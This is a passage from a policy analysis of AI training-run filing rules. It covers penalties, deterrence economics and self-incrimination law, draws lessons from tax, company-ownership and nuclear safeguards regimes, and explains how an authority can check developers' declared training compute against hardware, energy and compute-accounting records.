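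The FRONTIER Act is harder to interpret. Its text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a general penalty of up to $1 million for any violation of section 4 and treats each day as a separate violation. Section 4 includes the duty to register, so a developer that fails to register might owe up to $1 million a day on top of the $10,000 daily penalty specifically for not registering. But courts often let a specific provision displace a general one, and the bill doesn't say, as New York's law does, that the daily fine is in addition to other penalties. A developer would therefore have a good argument that $10,000 a day is the limit.

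That argument would not help a developer that hides completely, because such a developer would also have failed to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor and send quarterly summaries of its internal risks. The general penalty clearly applies to those duties, and three continuing violations could bring penalties of up to about $1.1 billion a year. The dispute matters mainly to a company that meets the bill's other requirements but neglects the form, and $10,000 a day seems reasonable for that. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and under such an order the company could no longer just pay the penalty and continue not to file.

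Europe's maximum fine depends on turnover, so it is lowest for laboratories that have not yet sold anything. These laboratories are also among the hardest to notice, so the authority most needs a large fine for them to make up for the low chance of detection.

Stricter duties also give developers more reason not to come forward. Suppose a training licence replaced the filing duty, the authority refused one application in ten, and a refusal cost the developer $1 billion in lost business. The expected cost of applying would rise from $10 million to $110 million, and a $300 million fine would deter developers from failing to apply only if the chance of detection exceeded 37%. If a government replaces a register with a licence without improving detection, fewer developers may come forward.

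### Costs that a fine does not measure

Becker's punishment term can in principle include anything the offender dislikes, but the arithmetic above includes only fines. For a well-known company, fines may be the smaller part of the loss. If a company worth $50 billion admitted to a secret training run and lost 5% of its value because customers, chip suppliers or lenders left, the loss would be $2.5 billion. A 0.4% chance of that loss would offset $10 million in compliance costs. A private group that uses its model only to trade would be less exposed, because it has no customers to lose.

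The gain from not filing also depends on whether the developer plans to sell the model. A company that wants to sell a model in Europe will eventually have to show it to the public and can expect questions about when it trained the model, so not filing may gain it a few months at most. A company that never intends to sell can stay silent for much longer.

An authority also cannot collect more than the offender owns. If a parent company puts a training run in a subsidiary with $20 million of assets, and the authority can collect only from the subsidiary, a $300 million fine is in effect a $20 million fine. The chance of detection needed to deter a failure to file then rises from 3.3% to 50%.

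An executive who decides not to file may win a promotion or a large bonus if the secret project succeeds, while shareholders pay any fine. Personal liability would change that, but the FRONTIER Act's penalties fall on developers, which it defines as entities. Other US laws punish failure to report more severely. The main federal law on hazardous waste allows prison for failing to report a release of dangerous substances, separately from any penalty for the release itself.

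### Penalties for filing late

That example comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, which adds voluntary confession to Becker's model. An offender can report the offence and pay a reduced penalty, r, or stay silent and face the full penalty, s, with probability p. The offender reports if

r ≤ p × s

If the authority sets r equal to p × s, offenders expect to pay the same as they would without the discount, so the law deters just as many offences. But the authority no longer has to examine the people who confess.

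Under a filing rule, the offence is missing the deadline. Suppose that 40 companies own large clusters and ten of them have an undeclared run. The authority examines a random 20% of the companies each year at $1 million each, and the full penalty is $300 million. Without a discount for late filing, it examines eight companies, spends $8 million and finds on average two of the ten runs. If it instead accepts late filings for $60 million, which is 20% of the full penalty, all ten companies come forward. The authority then examines 20% of the remaining 30, for $6 million. It saves $2 million and, more importantly, learns about all ten runs. Companies have no new reason to miss the deadline, because missing it costs $60 million on average either way.

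An authority would have to lower the charge further in practice. Kaplow and Shavell's offenders only have to pay, whereas a late filer also takes on the duties it had been avoiding. If those duties cost $10 million, the charge can be at most $50 million. If examinations also miss 40% of undeclared runs, the chance of detection falls to 12%, and the highest charge that would attract late filers falls to $26 million.

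The discount for late filing should shrink as evidence builds up. If a developer has a 5% chance of being discovered, it expects to lose $15 million by staying silent. If a cloud provider's records raise that chance to 50%, the expected loss rises to $150 million, and the authority can charge far more for a late filing. If an amnesty stayed open throughout, a developer could train in secret and file only when an investigator called.

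Neither the New York law nor the federal bill sets a lower rate for developers that come forward. A company that registers 200 days late owes $200,000 in New York or $2 million under the bill, the same as if officials had found it that day. Officials may choose not to pursue the money, but a company cannot count on that. A published scale of reduced penalties would be more useful, especially for firms that discover late that the law covers them and worry about drawing attention.

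Leniency cannot replace detection, though. If the fine is $300 million and compliance costs $10 million, a developer whose chance of discovery is below 3.3% would not file even if filing late carried no penalty. Kaplow and Shavell give the low chance of discovery as one reason people stay silent in practice, since some know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be found.

### Developers that cannot afford exposure

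How likely detection must be to deter a developer from not filing depends on how much the developer would lose if exposed. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies a similar question in cryptography, where parties want to compute a joint result from private data without showing the data to one another. Earlier work had mostly assumed either that the parties would follow the rules while trying to learn what they could, or that they would do anything at all. Methods that protected against parties who would do anything were usually too slow to use.

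Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate kind of adversary, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They argue that this describes many companies and governments, for which the embarrassment would be too damaging. A protocol secure against such an adversary must expose an attempt to cheat with at least some known probability, called the deterrence factor, ε, but it does not have to make cheating impossible.

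In one of their protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one at random to check them. A single rigged copy among three escapes with probability one third. The protocol also splits each piece of secret input into random shares, to stop a cheat from learning it in another way. With ℓ copies and m shares,

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m))

so three copies and three shares give a deterrence factor of 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. Ten of each give about nine tenths. The protection is far cheaper than a guarantee against every possible attack, because the checker only has to make cheating a bad bet.

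A regulator can use random inspections in the same way. A covert developer also has to stay hidden for the whole training run and for as long as it uses the model. If the authority has an independent 5% chance of finding it each month, the chance over a year is 46%. But if the authority does not know that a building exists, repeatedly inspecting other buildings will not help.

The comparison is also limited because a regulator has to estimate ε, whereas cryptographers can prove its value from the design of the protocol. Aumann and Lindell also caution that some adversaries will risk being caught if the gain is large enough. A foreign defence ministry may care little about exposure, and a company close to bankruptcy may have no reputation left to protect. The model best fits a known company that hides one training run, because it has customers and a reputation to lose.

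Aumann and Lindell distinguish between a cheat who learns the secret data even when caught and one who learns nothing if caught. Deterrence is stronger when the caught cheat learns nothing, for the same reason that fewer people would rob banks if they always had to return the money. A developer that pays a fine but keeps its model is like the cheat who still learns the data. If the model is worth $2 billion to its owner, a $300 million fine may be an acceptable expense. An order to stop using the model would take away the gain.

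### Can a developer refuse to incriminate itself?

A developer that has already broken the law might object that filing amounts to a confession. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says nobody can be forced to testify against themselves in a criminal case, and this protection has defeated a registration law before.

In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm. The law required registration of weapons that criminals favoured, such as machine guns and sawn-off shotguns, but exempted most people who had made or acquired them lawfully. The duty to register therefore fell mainly on people who had broken the law's other rules, and registering would have given prosecutors evidence against them. The Court ruled that the privilege against self-incrimination was a full defence to the charge.

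The Court left the registration law in force for people who could not claim the privilege, and Congress fixed the rest. Under the amended law, people who lawfully make or import such a weapon register it, and anyone who passes it on reports the transfer. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this version in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

AI filing rules look much more like the amended firearms law. Training a large model is legal, and most of the companies that must file have done nothing wrong. The Court in *Haynes* contrasted a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities" with an ordinary regulated field, and AI development belongs in the second category. A law that made large training runs a crime and also required people to register them would be more vulnerable to a self-incrimination challenge.

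A company could not defend itself by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court restated a rule from 1906 that the privilege belongs to people and not to corporations. Randy Braswell ran two small companies and was the sole shareholder of one of them. He argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. The Court held, five to four, that he had to produce the records, however small the companies were, because he held them on the companies' behalf. But prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had handed them over.

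The rule also covers partnerships and trade unions. A brief by the Department of Justice (2019) quotes a trial court that applied it to limited liability companies, a common form for small US firms. Someone who runs a business in their own name, without a company, has more protection, but few such people could pay for a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

Threatening executives with prison would strengthen the incentive to file, but it could also make them less willing to talk once an investigation began, because they personally have the right to stay silent when investigators question them about crimes they may have committed. The company would still have to hand over its records.

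### The objection that only the honest pay

Critics can object that filing rules burden careful developers, who register, hire auditors and answer questions, while reckless ones ignore the law and spend the money on chips. In New York, developers who don't file also raise the bills of those who do, because the developers on the register share the cost of running it. If ten developers owed equal shares of a $5 million budget, each would pay $500,000. If two of them did not file, the other eight would each pay $625,000. The New York State Senate's text lets the office recover unpaid shares, but only from developers it finds.

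Honest filings make dishonest developers easier to catch. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority needs to examine only the people who have not reported. Suppose an authority knows of 50 companies with large clusters, five of which are hiding a training run, and can examine five companies a year. With no filing rule, each of the five hiding a run has a 10% chance of being examined. Now suppose 35 companies file and 15 do not, either because they are hiding something or because they have trained nothing above the threshold. If the authority examines only those 15, the chance rises to 33%. With a $50 million fine, the expected penalty rises from $5 million to $16.7 million. If compliance costs $10 million, hiding is then no longer worthwhile.

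An authority should also examine some companies that have filed, because a company may declare four runs and hide a fifth. Reserving one in five examinations for these companies would lower the others' chance of being examined to 27%, which is still enough to deter them in this example. The filings also have to contain something an authority can check, which New York's list of owners and addresses does not.

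The reply works only for developers on the authority's list of possible suspects. Other companies' filings do little to help the authority find a group that rents its chips in small lots, so the objection holds for that group unless the authority has another source of evidence.

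## How self-declaration has worked for taxes, company ownership and nuclear material

AI filing rules are too new to have much of a record, but older systems are a useful guide to how people behave when they are legally required to report on themselves. Tax authorities can check most of the income they tax against what employers and banks report paying people. The US government had much less to check the filings in its register of company owners against. Nuclear inspectors relied almost entirely on what governments told them until 1991, when they learned how much Iraq had left out of its declarations.

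### Tax returns

The IRS (2024), the US federal tax agency, projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, about 15% of what they owed. People who filed on time but understated their tax accounted for $539 billion of this. Another $94 billion was tax that people reported but did not pay, and people who did not file on time owed the remaining $63 billion.

The projections draw mainly on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, the latest set the IRS had finished. Some of these audits are random, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tax Gap* explains that random sampling catches cheats whom the agency's usual tools might miss. The IRS estimates for those years show that the share of income people misreport depends on who else reports it.

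| Who else reports the income | Example | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| An employer, which also withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| A third party, which withholds nothing | Interest and dividends | 6% |
| Nobody, or almost nobody | A sole trader's takings | 55% |

Withholding means that the employer sends part of the wage to the tax agency before paying the worker the rest. Income with little or no third-party reporting accounted for $179 billion of the $381 billion in income tax that individuals avoided by underreporting, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*.

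Third-party reporting probably does not explain the whole difference. A sole trader has to work out a profit from a year of receipts and will make more honest mistakes than an employee whose wage is one number on a payslip. Someone who wants to hide income may also choose a trade where customers pay cash.

The low figure for people who do not file, 9% of the total, may not apply to AI, because the IRS can spot many of these people from income reports that employers and banks have already sent it. The agency also cautions that its projections do not fully cover foreign income, illegal activity or digital assets, because it lacks the data. An AI authority that receives only developers' filings has no independent data on any company.

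A Danish experiment provides cleaner evidence. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed income tax returns. They randomly chose half for a thorough audit and left the other half unaudited. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves, telling some that an audit was certain and others that the chance was one in two.

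Danish tax auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for this income, compared with 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so out of every 10,000 kroner of income, taxpayers hid about 29 of the 9,500 that third parties had reported and 185 of the other 500. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), NBER's summary of the study, concludes that evasion is low mainly because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult, and less because people are reluctant to cheat.

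People whom the tax authority had audited reported more of their income the following year. So did people who received a letter warning of an audit, especially if it said the audit was certain. Higher tax rates increased evasion only slightly, so the chance of detection seems to have mattered more than how much people could gain by evading.

Kleven and colleagues assigned audits and letters at random but could not assign kinds of income, so the comparison between 0.3% and 37% shares some of the weakness of the American figures. The auditors probably also missed some cash income, which would put the true rate for self-reported income above 37%. A more serious limit in applying this to AI is that everyone in the sample had filed a return, so the experiment is good evidence about how to get honest figures from filers but did not test how to find people who don't file.

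Employers report their staff's wages and gain little by hiding them, since they want to deduct them from their own taxable profit. Some of the largest AI developers are more like sole traders, who have no employer to report their income. A company that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider to report it, and a provider that rents chips to a developer may own shares in that developer, which could give the provider a reason not to report. Regulators could still use cloud providers' reports to check filings about rented chips, much as tax authorities use employers' reports to check wages.

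### Company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small US companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them. Congress wanted to expose shell companies, which exist only on paper and can hide the people who profit from a crime. Each company had to name everyone who held at least 25% of it or had "substantial control" over it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury office, opened the register in January 2024 and gave existing companies a year to file.

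FinCEN expected reports from an estimated 32,556,929 companies, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Companies had to decide for themselves whether one of 23 exemptions applied, so FinCEN could not simply compare the reports with a list of names.

In November 2024, The Tax Adviser, an accounting magazine, reported that companies had filed 6.5 million ownership reports. Many came from companies formed that year, which had 90 days to file. PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports* put the total at about 9.5 million on 1 December, a month before the deadline for older companies, and rising by a million a week. At that pace, about 43% of the expected reports would have arrived by the deadline, though a last-minute rush might have raised the figure.

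On 3 December, a federal court in Texas suspended the requirement nationwide. The Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026) describes what followed. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025, but a second court order kept the requirement suspended until mid-February. Two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would not penalise US companies, and on 26 March it exempted them altogether, removing more than 99% of the companies that had been due to report. Most companies therefore never faced an enforced deadline, and nobody can say how many would have defied one.

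Most of the companies that had not filed were probably not hiding anything. Wolters Kluwer (2024), which sells filing services, polled 4,427 businesses at a webinar in November 2024. Of these, 37% were waiting until closer to the deadline, 32% were not sure that they had to file, 12% lacked the resources and 9% believed that the law did not apply to them. The poll probably understates ignorance of the law, because people who had never heard of it were less likely to attend. The poll does not measure concealment, because money launderers were unlikely to admit to it.

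The weeks after the court order provide better evidence. CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025) reports that nearly 4.5 million filings arrived between 3 December and 16 January, although filing was mandatory for only three days of that period. A lawyer at a filing-software firm said many clients had already done the work and wanted to finish. These companies had been late or undecided, but were clearly not hiding.

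Even well-informed companies found the law hard to apply. Thomas Niederkofler, whose property investment firm had filed dozens of reports, told CFO Brew that deciding who had substantial control required judgement and that FinCEN had given too little guidance. FinCEN's contact centre had opened more than 355,000 enquiries by the end of 2025, according to Treasury OIG, but its officials would only explain the rules, not tell a particular company whether it had to report. An AI authority could do better because it would deal with only a few dozen developers and could give each one a written answer. A developer that had received one could no longer claim to be unsure whether it had to file.

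In mid-January 2025, about 18 million expected reports were missing. FinCEN also could not tell a shell company that laundered drug money from a hairdresser who had not heard of the law. Missing AI filings would be easier to investigate if few companies had to file and officials knew which ones. If three of 40 known companies did not file, an official could telephone all three.

A filing duty can still help prosecutors once investigators have found a hidden activity in some other way. GAO describes a California financial executive who pleaded guilty in 2020 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business as part of a tax and securities fraud. A separate federal rule required the executive to register the business with FinCEN, and the executive had not done so. Prosecutors could likewise charge a developer with failing to file for an undeclared training run.

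The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information US citizens and residents had already supplied, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). It argued that the requirement made law-abiding small businesses spend time and money and gave the police little of value. Two county prosecutors have sued to save the records. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports their argument that the government has to collect the information in advance because nobody can know which companies will need investigating. The Treasury's argument is much weaker against an AI register, which would burden dozens of firms instead of 33 million, but the prosecutors' argument applies to AI almost unchanged, because an authority cannot tell beforehand which training run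 will produce a dangerous model.

The Act has survived in court so far. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges in October 2026, as Pinner (2026) reports in *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. But the Treasury has narrowed the duty to report by regulation, using a clause that lets it exempt more classes of company. Twenty states and the District of Columbia are suing to reverse this. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, US companies remain exempt in the meantime, and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

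A filing duty in a statute is therefore less secure if officials can narrow it. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting the office that runs its register raise the thresholds. A state law can also narrow when a federal law does. GAO notes that New York created its own ownership register for limited liability companies but borrowed the federal definition of who must report, so its register now covers only foreign companies. New York's AI law avoids this weakness by setting its own thresholds.

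The loss of the ownership register may also make it harder for AI regulators to find covert developers. If a private group rented chips through four small US companies, their ownership reports could have revealed that one person controlled all four. The law allowed federal agencies to consult the reports only for purposes such as national security and law enforcement, but a search for a covert developer might well have qualified.

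### Nuclear material

A government that wants a nuclear bomb has stronger reasons to hide than most tax evaders, and it controls the territory that inspectors need to enter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under agreements based on a model from the early 1970s, each state declares its material and the plants that hold it, keeps accounts and reports changes. Inspectors measure the stock and calculate

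material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should finish with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 107 kg, they have to find out whether the missing 3 kg is a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a diversion. Cameras and seals help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

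The agreements covered all of a state's nuclear material, and the IAEA could ask to inspect a site that the state had not declared. But in practice, inspectors went to declared plants and to agreed points inside them. They had few ways of learning about anything else, so the IAEA rarely had grounds to request a special inspection. An AI authority has much the same problem if it must show that a company is covered before it can demand information.

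Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors who visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year found the declared reactor fuel in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its nuclear programme and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq at first denied having anything more to declare, but in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large pieces of uranium-enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Over the following months, the inspectors uncovered work on several methods of enrichment and on the design of a weapon. Thousands of people had taken part, some of them at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited.

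The inspectors' accounts of the declared fuel had been accurate, but they revealed nothing about the rest of the programme. Even the declared fuel was at risk, because after invading Kuwait in 1990 Iraq had begun a crash effort to turn it into a bomb and planned to remove it between inspections.

In 1992, the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to inspect undeclared sites and asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build one. Until then, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997, the board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement now in force in more than 140 states. It requires states to also declare uranium mines, research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with two hours'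 notice, and take swabs to look for traces of uranium or plutonium.

These wider declarations are useful because inspectors can compare them with one another. If a state's factories have made parts for 5,000 centrifuges and its declared plants contain 2,000, the state has to explain where the other 3,000 went. Without the protocol, the IAEA confirms only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use, not that the state has no undeclared material.

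Iran was not applying the protocol when it built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, four days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years, and US officials believed that Iran wrote only because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. The plant had not yet started enriching uranium, so the swabs that inspectors rely on elsewhere would have been little help in finding it.

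Iran replied that it had reported the plant early. It had accepted the 1992 notice rule in 2003, but in 2007 it announced that it was returning to the older rule, which let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA answered that a state could not withdraw from the 1992 rule on its own. An AI developer in Europe could similarly dispute when it "knew" that its model would cross the threshold. Tying the deadline to when the developer commits chips would leave less room for dispute, as the 1992 rule did by tying notice to the decision to build.

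### What carries over to AI

AI developers are more like nuclear states than taxpayers, in that few organisations can afford to train above the thresholds, and those that can need thousands of specialised chips from a small number of manufacturers. An authority could track these chips, as the IAEA tracks centrifuge parts, and compare a company's chip purchases with the training it has declared. A national authority also has an advantage over the IAEA, because it can ask a court to order a company to admit inspectors, while international inspectors need a government's consent.

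Random audits, which tax authorities use, are less useful when there are few developers. The IRS can estimate misreporting from thousands of audits, but an AI authority would have a tiny sample. Suppose four out of 40 companies are hiding a training run and the authority examines eight at random. Even if an examination always uncovers a hidden run, there is a 39% chance that the authority will miss all four companies. It would do better to examine all 40 over a few years, or to start with companies whose declarations do not match their chips.

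Training also leaves fewer physical traces than uranium enrichment. Enrichment scatters particles that a swab can pick up years later, even after the operator has cleaned the building. When a training run ends, the chips are physically much as they were before. The remaining evidence is files such as logs, which the developer can delete, and the model itself, which the developer can copy to another country. Investigators therefore have to look while the run is under way or find records that somebody else keeps, such as electricity bills and cloud invoices. The run may also be short. Iraq worked on enrichment for most of the 1980s, whereas 5,000 H100 chips could pass the European threshold in 58 days, well within the gap between two annual inspections.

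The hardest difference to overcome is that AI chips have many lawful uses. An enrichment plant does little except enrich uranium, so an undeclared one is itself strong evidence of a violation. A developer could use the same 5,000 chips for those 58 days to answer customers' questions, run drug simulations or train a dozen models that each stay below the threshold. The building might look much the same from the outside, so an inspector who finds the cluster still has to establish what the chips were doing.

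## Checking the training compute that developers declare

A company's own figure for training compute is the most basic record of what its chips were doing. A developer can calculate this figure from the model and its training data, or from the chips and how long they ran. An authority with the same inputs can repeat both calculations.

### Two formulas

The parameter method uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

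C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

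Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example. It dates from July 2024, so it is an old model by now, but Meta published more about it than most developers reveal about their newer ones. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the training budget that Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The formula leaves out some of the computation that long texts require. When Erben and colleagues included it, they got 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula's result is only about 6% too low.

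The hardware method uses the chips instead:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, usually between 20% and 60%, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reports that the model took 30.84 million hours of H100 time, equal to 16,384 chips running for about 78 days. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Notes on the project by Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, record an actual speed of 400 trillion, or about 40% utilisation:

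30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware result is about 16% higher than the parameter result. The work on long texts explains roughly half of the gap. The rest may come from time lost to breakdowns or from changes in speed, which ranged from 380 to 430 trillion operations a second across the configurations in Lockwood's notes.

An official can easily misapply either formula. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should include only the active parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters that activates 50 billion per token needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. An official who used the total number of parameters would get 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model exceeded both the European and the New York thresholds. With the hardware method, the usual mistake is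 to use the chip's speed for the wrong number format. An H100 is twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit speed, with the same utilisation, would report half the compute it used.

Both methods also have to cover every phase of training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to improve the model's reasoning after the main training phase. An authority that checked only the main phase would miss that compute.

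Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures, but they would rely mainly on the hardware method, partly because it reveals less about the model. It can also give a useful estimate when some inputs are missing. If Meta had declared only its chip-hours, an official could have applied the usual range of utilisation and estimated between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to show that the model was above the European threshold and below New York's.

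### Comparing the figures with each other and with energy records

Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and they treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They don't say how an authority should respond to a fourfold gap. Asking for the inputs would probably be best, since a mistake such as counting inactive parameters could easily produce a gap of that size.

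Smaller gaps matter near a threshold. A developer might honestly calculate 8 × 10^24 from parameters and 1.5 × 10^25 from hardware, but only the second figure is above the European threshold. An authority could avoid a dispute over which figure counts by requiring notice whenever either one crosses the threshold.

Energy records provide another estimate. At the H100's rated power of 700 watts, 30.84 million chip-hours would use 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. An authority would work backwards from electricity to chip-hours. Suppose a data centre's meter shows 30 GWh, and cooling and other equipment add 40% to what the chips themselves use. The chips then used 21.4 GWh, or about 30.6 million chip-hours at their rated power. If the developer declared only 7 million, which would put the run just below 10^25 FLOP, the authority could ask it to account for the other 23.6 million.

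The estimate is rough because a chip's actual power use depends on how heavily it is used. The forum discussion *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint* quotes Meta making this point about an earlier model. Meta's calculation for that model also left out cooling, networking and the rest of the servers.

None of these comparisons will catch a developer that falsifies all its figures consistently. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. This takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 88 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The company instead declares 7.5 trillion tokens and 26 days. The parameter method now gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method gives 8.9 × 10^24. The results agree because the company chose a false total first and calculated both declared figures from it.

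To expose the fraud, the authority needs a figure that the company did not supply. The electricity supplier's meter might show that the chips used about 15 GWh over 88 days, whereas the declared run would have needed only 4.4 GWh. If the company rented its chips, the cloud provider's records could reveal a similar gap. But the company could reply that its chips spent the other 62 days answering customers' questions. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing documents cannot settle such a dispute, and that direct verification would require giving the authority or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

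### Four things to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, sets out four subgoals for a complete check. The paper concerns agreements between states, but the subgoals apply equally well to a national filing rule.

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says | It trained on 25 trillion tokens and declared 7.5 trillion |
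| 1B | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | A model fails a safety test that the developer says it passed |
| 2A | The declared uses account for the computing at known data centres | A company hides one training run among its other work |
| 2B | Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips for a violation | A group trains a model at a site that the authority has never heard of |

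Comparing formulas and energy bills is a weak way to pursue subgoal 1A. Even a perfect check of declared models would miss an undeclared one, just as inspections of Iraq's declared nuclear sites missed its secret programme. A filing rule therefore depends heavily on subgoal 2A, and on 2B for sites the authority doesn't know about. Subgoal 1B matters more for a licence than for a filing rule, because the authority would have to judge the model itself.

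### Compute accounting

Compute accounting serves subgoal 2A and works much like the way nuclear inspectors account for a plant's uranium. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it, a data centre operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check the entries. The operator must then show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

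Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and its operator accounts for a period of 90 days.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Total capacity | 21.6 |
| Declared training run | 8.0 |
| Answering users' requests | 9.0 |
| Small experiments | 2.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.4 |
| Unexplained remainder | 1.2 |

At 40% utilisation, a training run needs about 7 million chip-hours to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours would provide only 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little for an undeclared run above the threshold.

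This reasoning works only if the other entries are true. If inspectors cannot confirm that 9 million chip-hours went to answering users, the unverified total rises to 10.2 million, enough for about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An authority should therefore worry less about the remainder than about the unverified total, and check the largest entries first.

Remainders can also add up. Six data centres with 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours each would have 7.2 million in total, just enough for a run above the threshold if the company could train one model across all six. An authority would have to add up the remainders from all of a company's sites and carry them over from one quarter to the next. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centres for this reason.

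Inspectors can verify a declared training run by rerunning a few randomly chosen segments from their saved starting points. They check that the results match and that the work takes about as long as the company said. The timing matters because a company could exaggerate how long a declared job took and use the spare hours for something else. Large AI computations are hard to reproduce down to the last digit, so inspectors have to allow some difference in the results, but not enough to hide fraud.

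They would not have to repeat very much. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the chance of finding at least one false record as

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number that inspectors check at random. If 5% are false, 60 checks will find one with a probability of 95%. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,200 checks for a similar result.

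Inspectors could use a power meter to set an upper limit on total computing, but the limit would be loose because the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing an operator could do before its electricity use looked too high for the declared work. On an Nvidia A100, they measured from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mainly on the number format. In the worst case, the hidden work could amount to 116% of what the chips could have done at full speed in the declared format, since hidden work may use a faster format. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the limit would fall to 5.9%.

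If the A100 result also holds for the H100, 5.9% of the full capacity of the example's 10,000 chips over 90 days is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. For 100,000 chips, it is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Inspectors therefore need a much smaller percentage error at the largest data centres, because the legal threshold does not rise with the size of the site.

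### Telling training from other work

The largest entry in the example is answering users' requests, so inspectors would like a way to confirm that those chips were not training a model. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. In a passage that Willison quotes, Meta reported that the chips training Llama 3 could all raise or lower their power use together, changing the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. Users' requests arrive at different times, so the power used to answer them varies less regularly.

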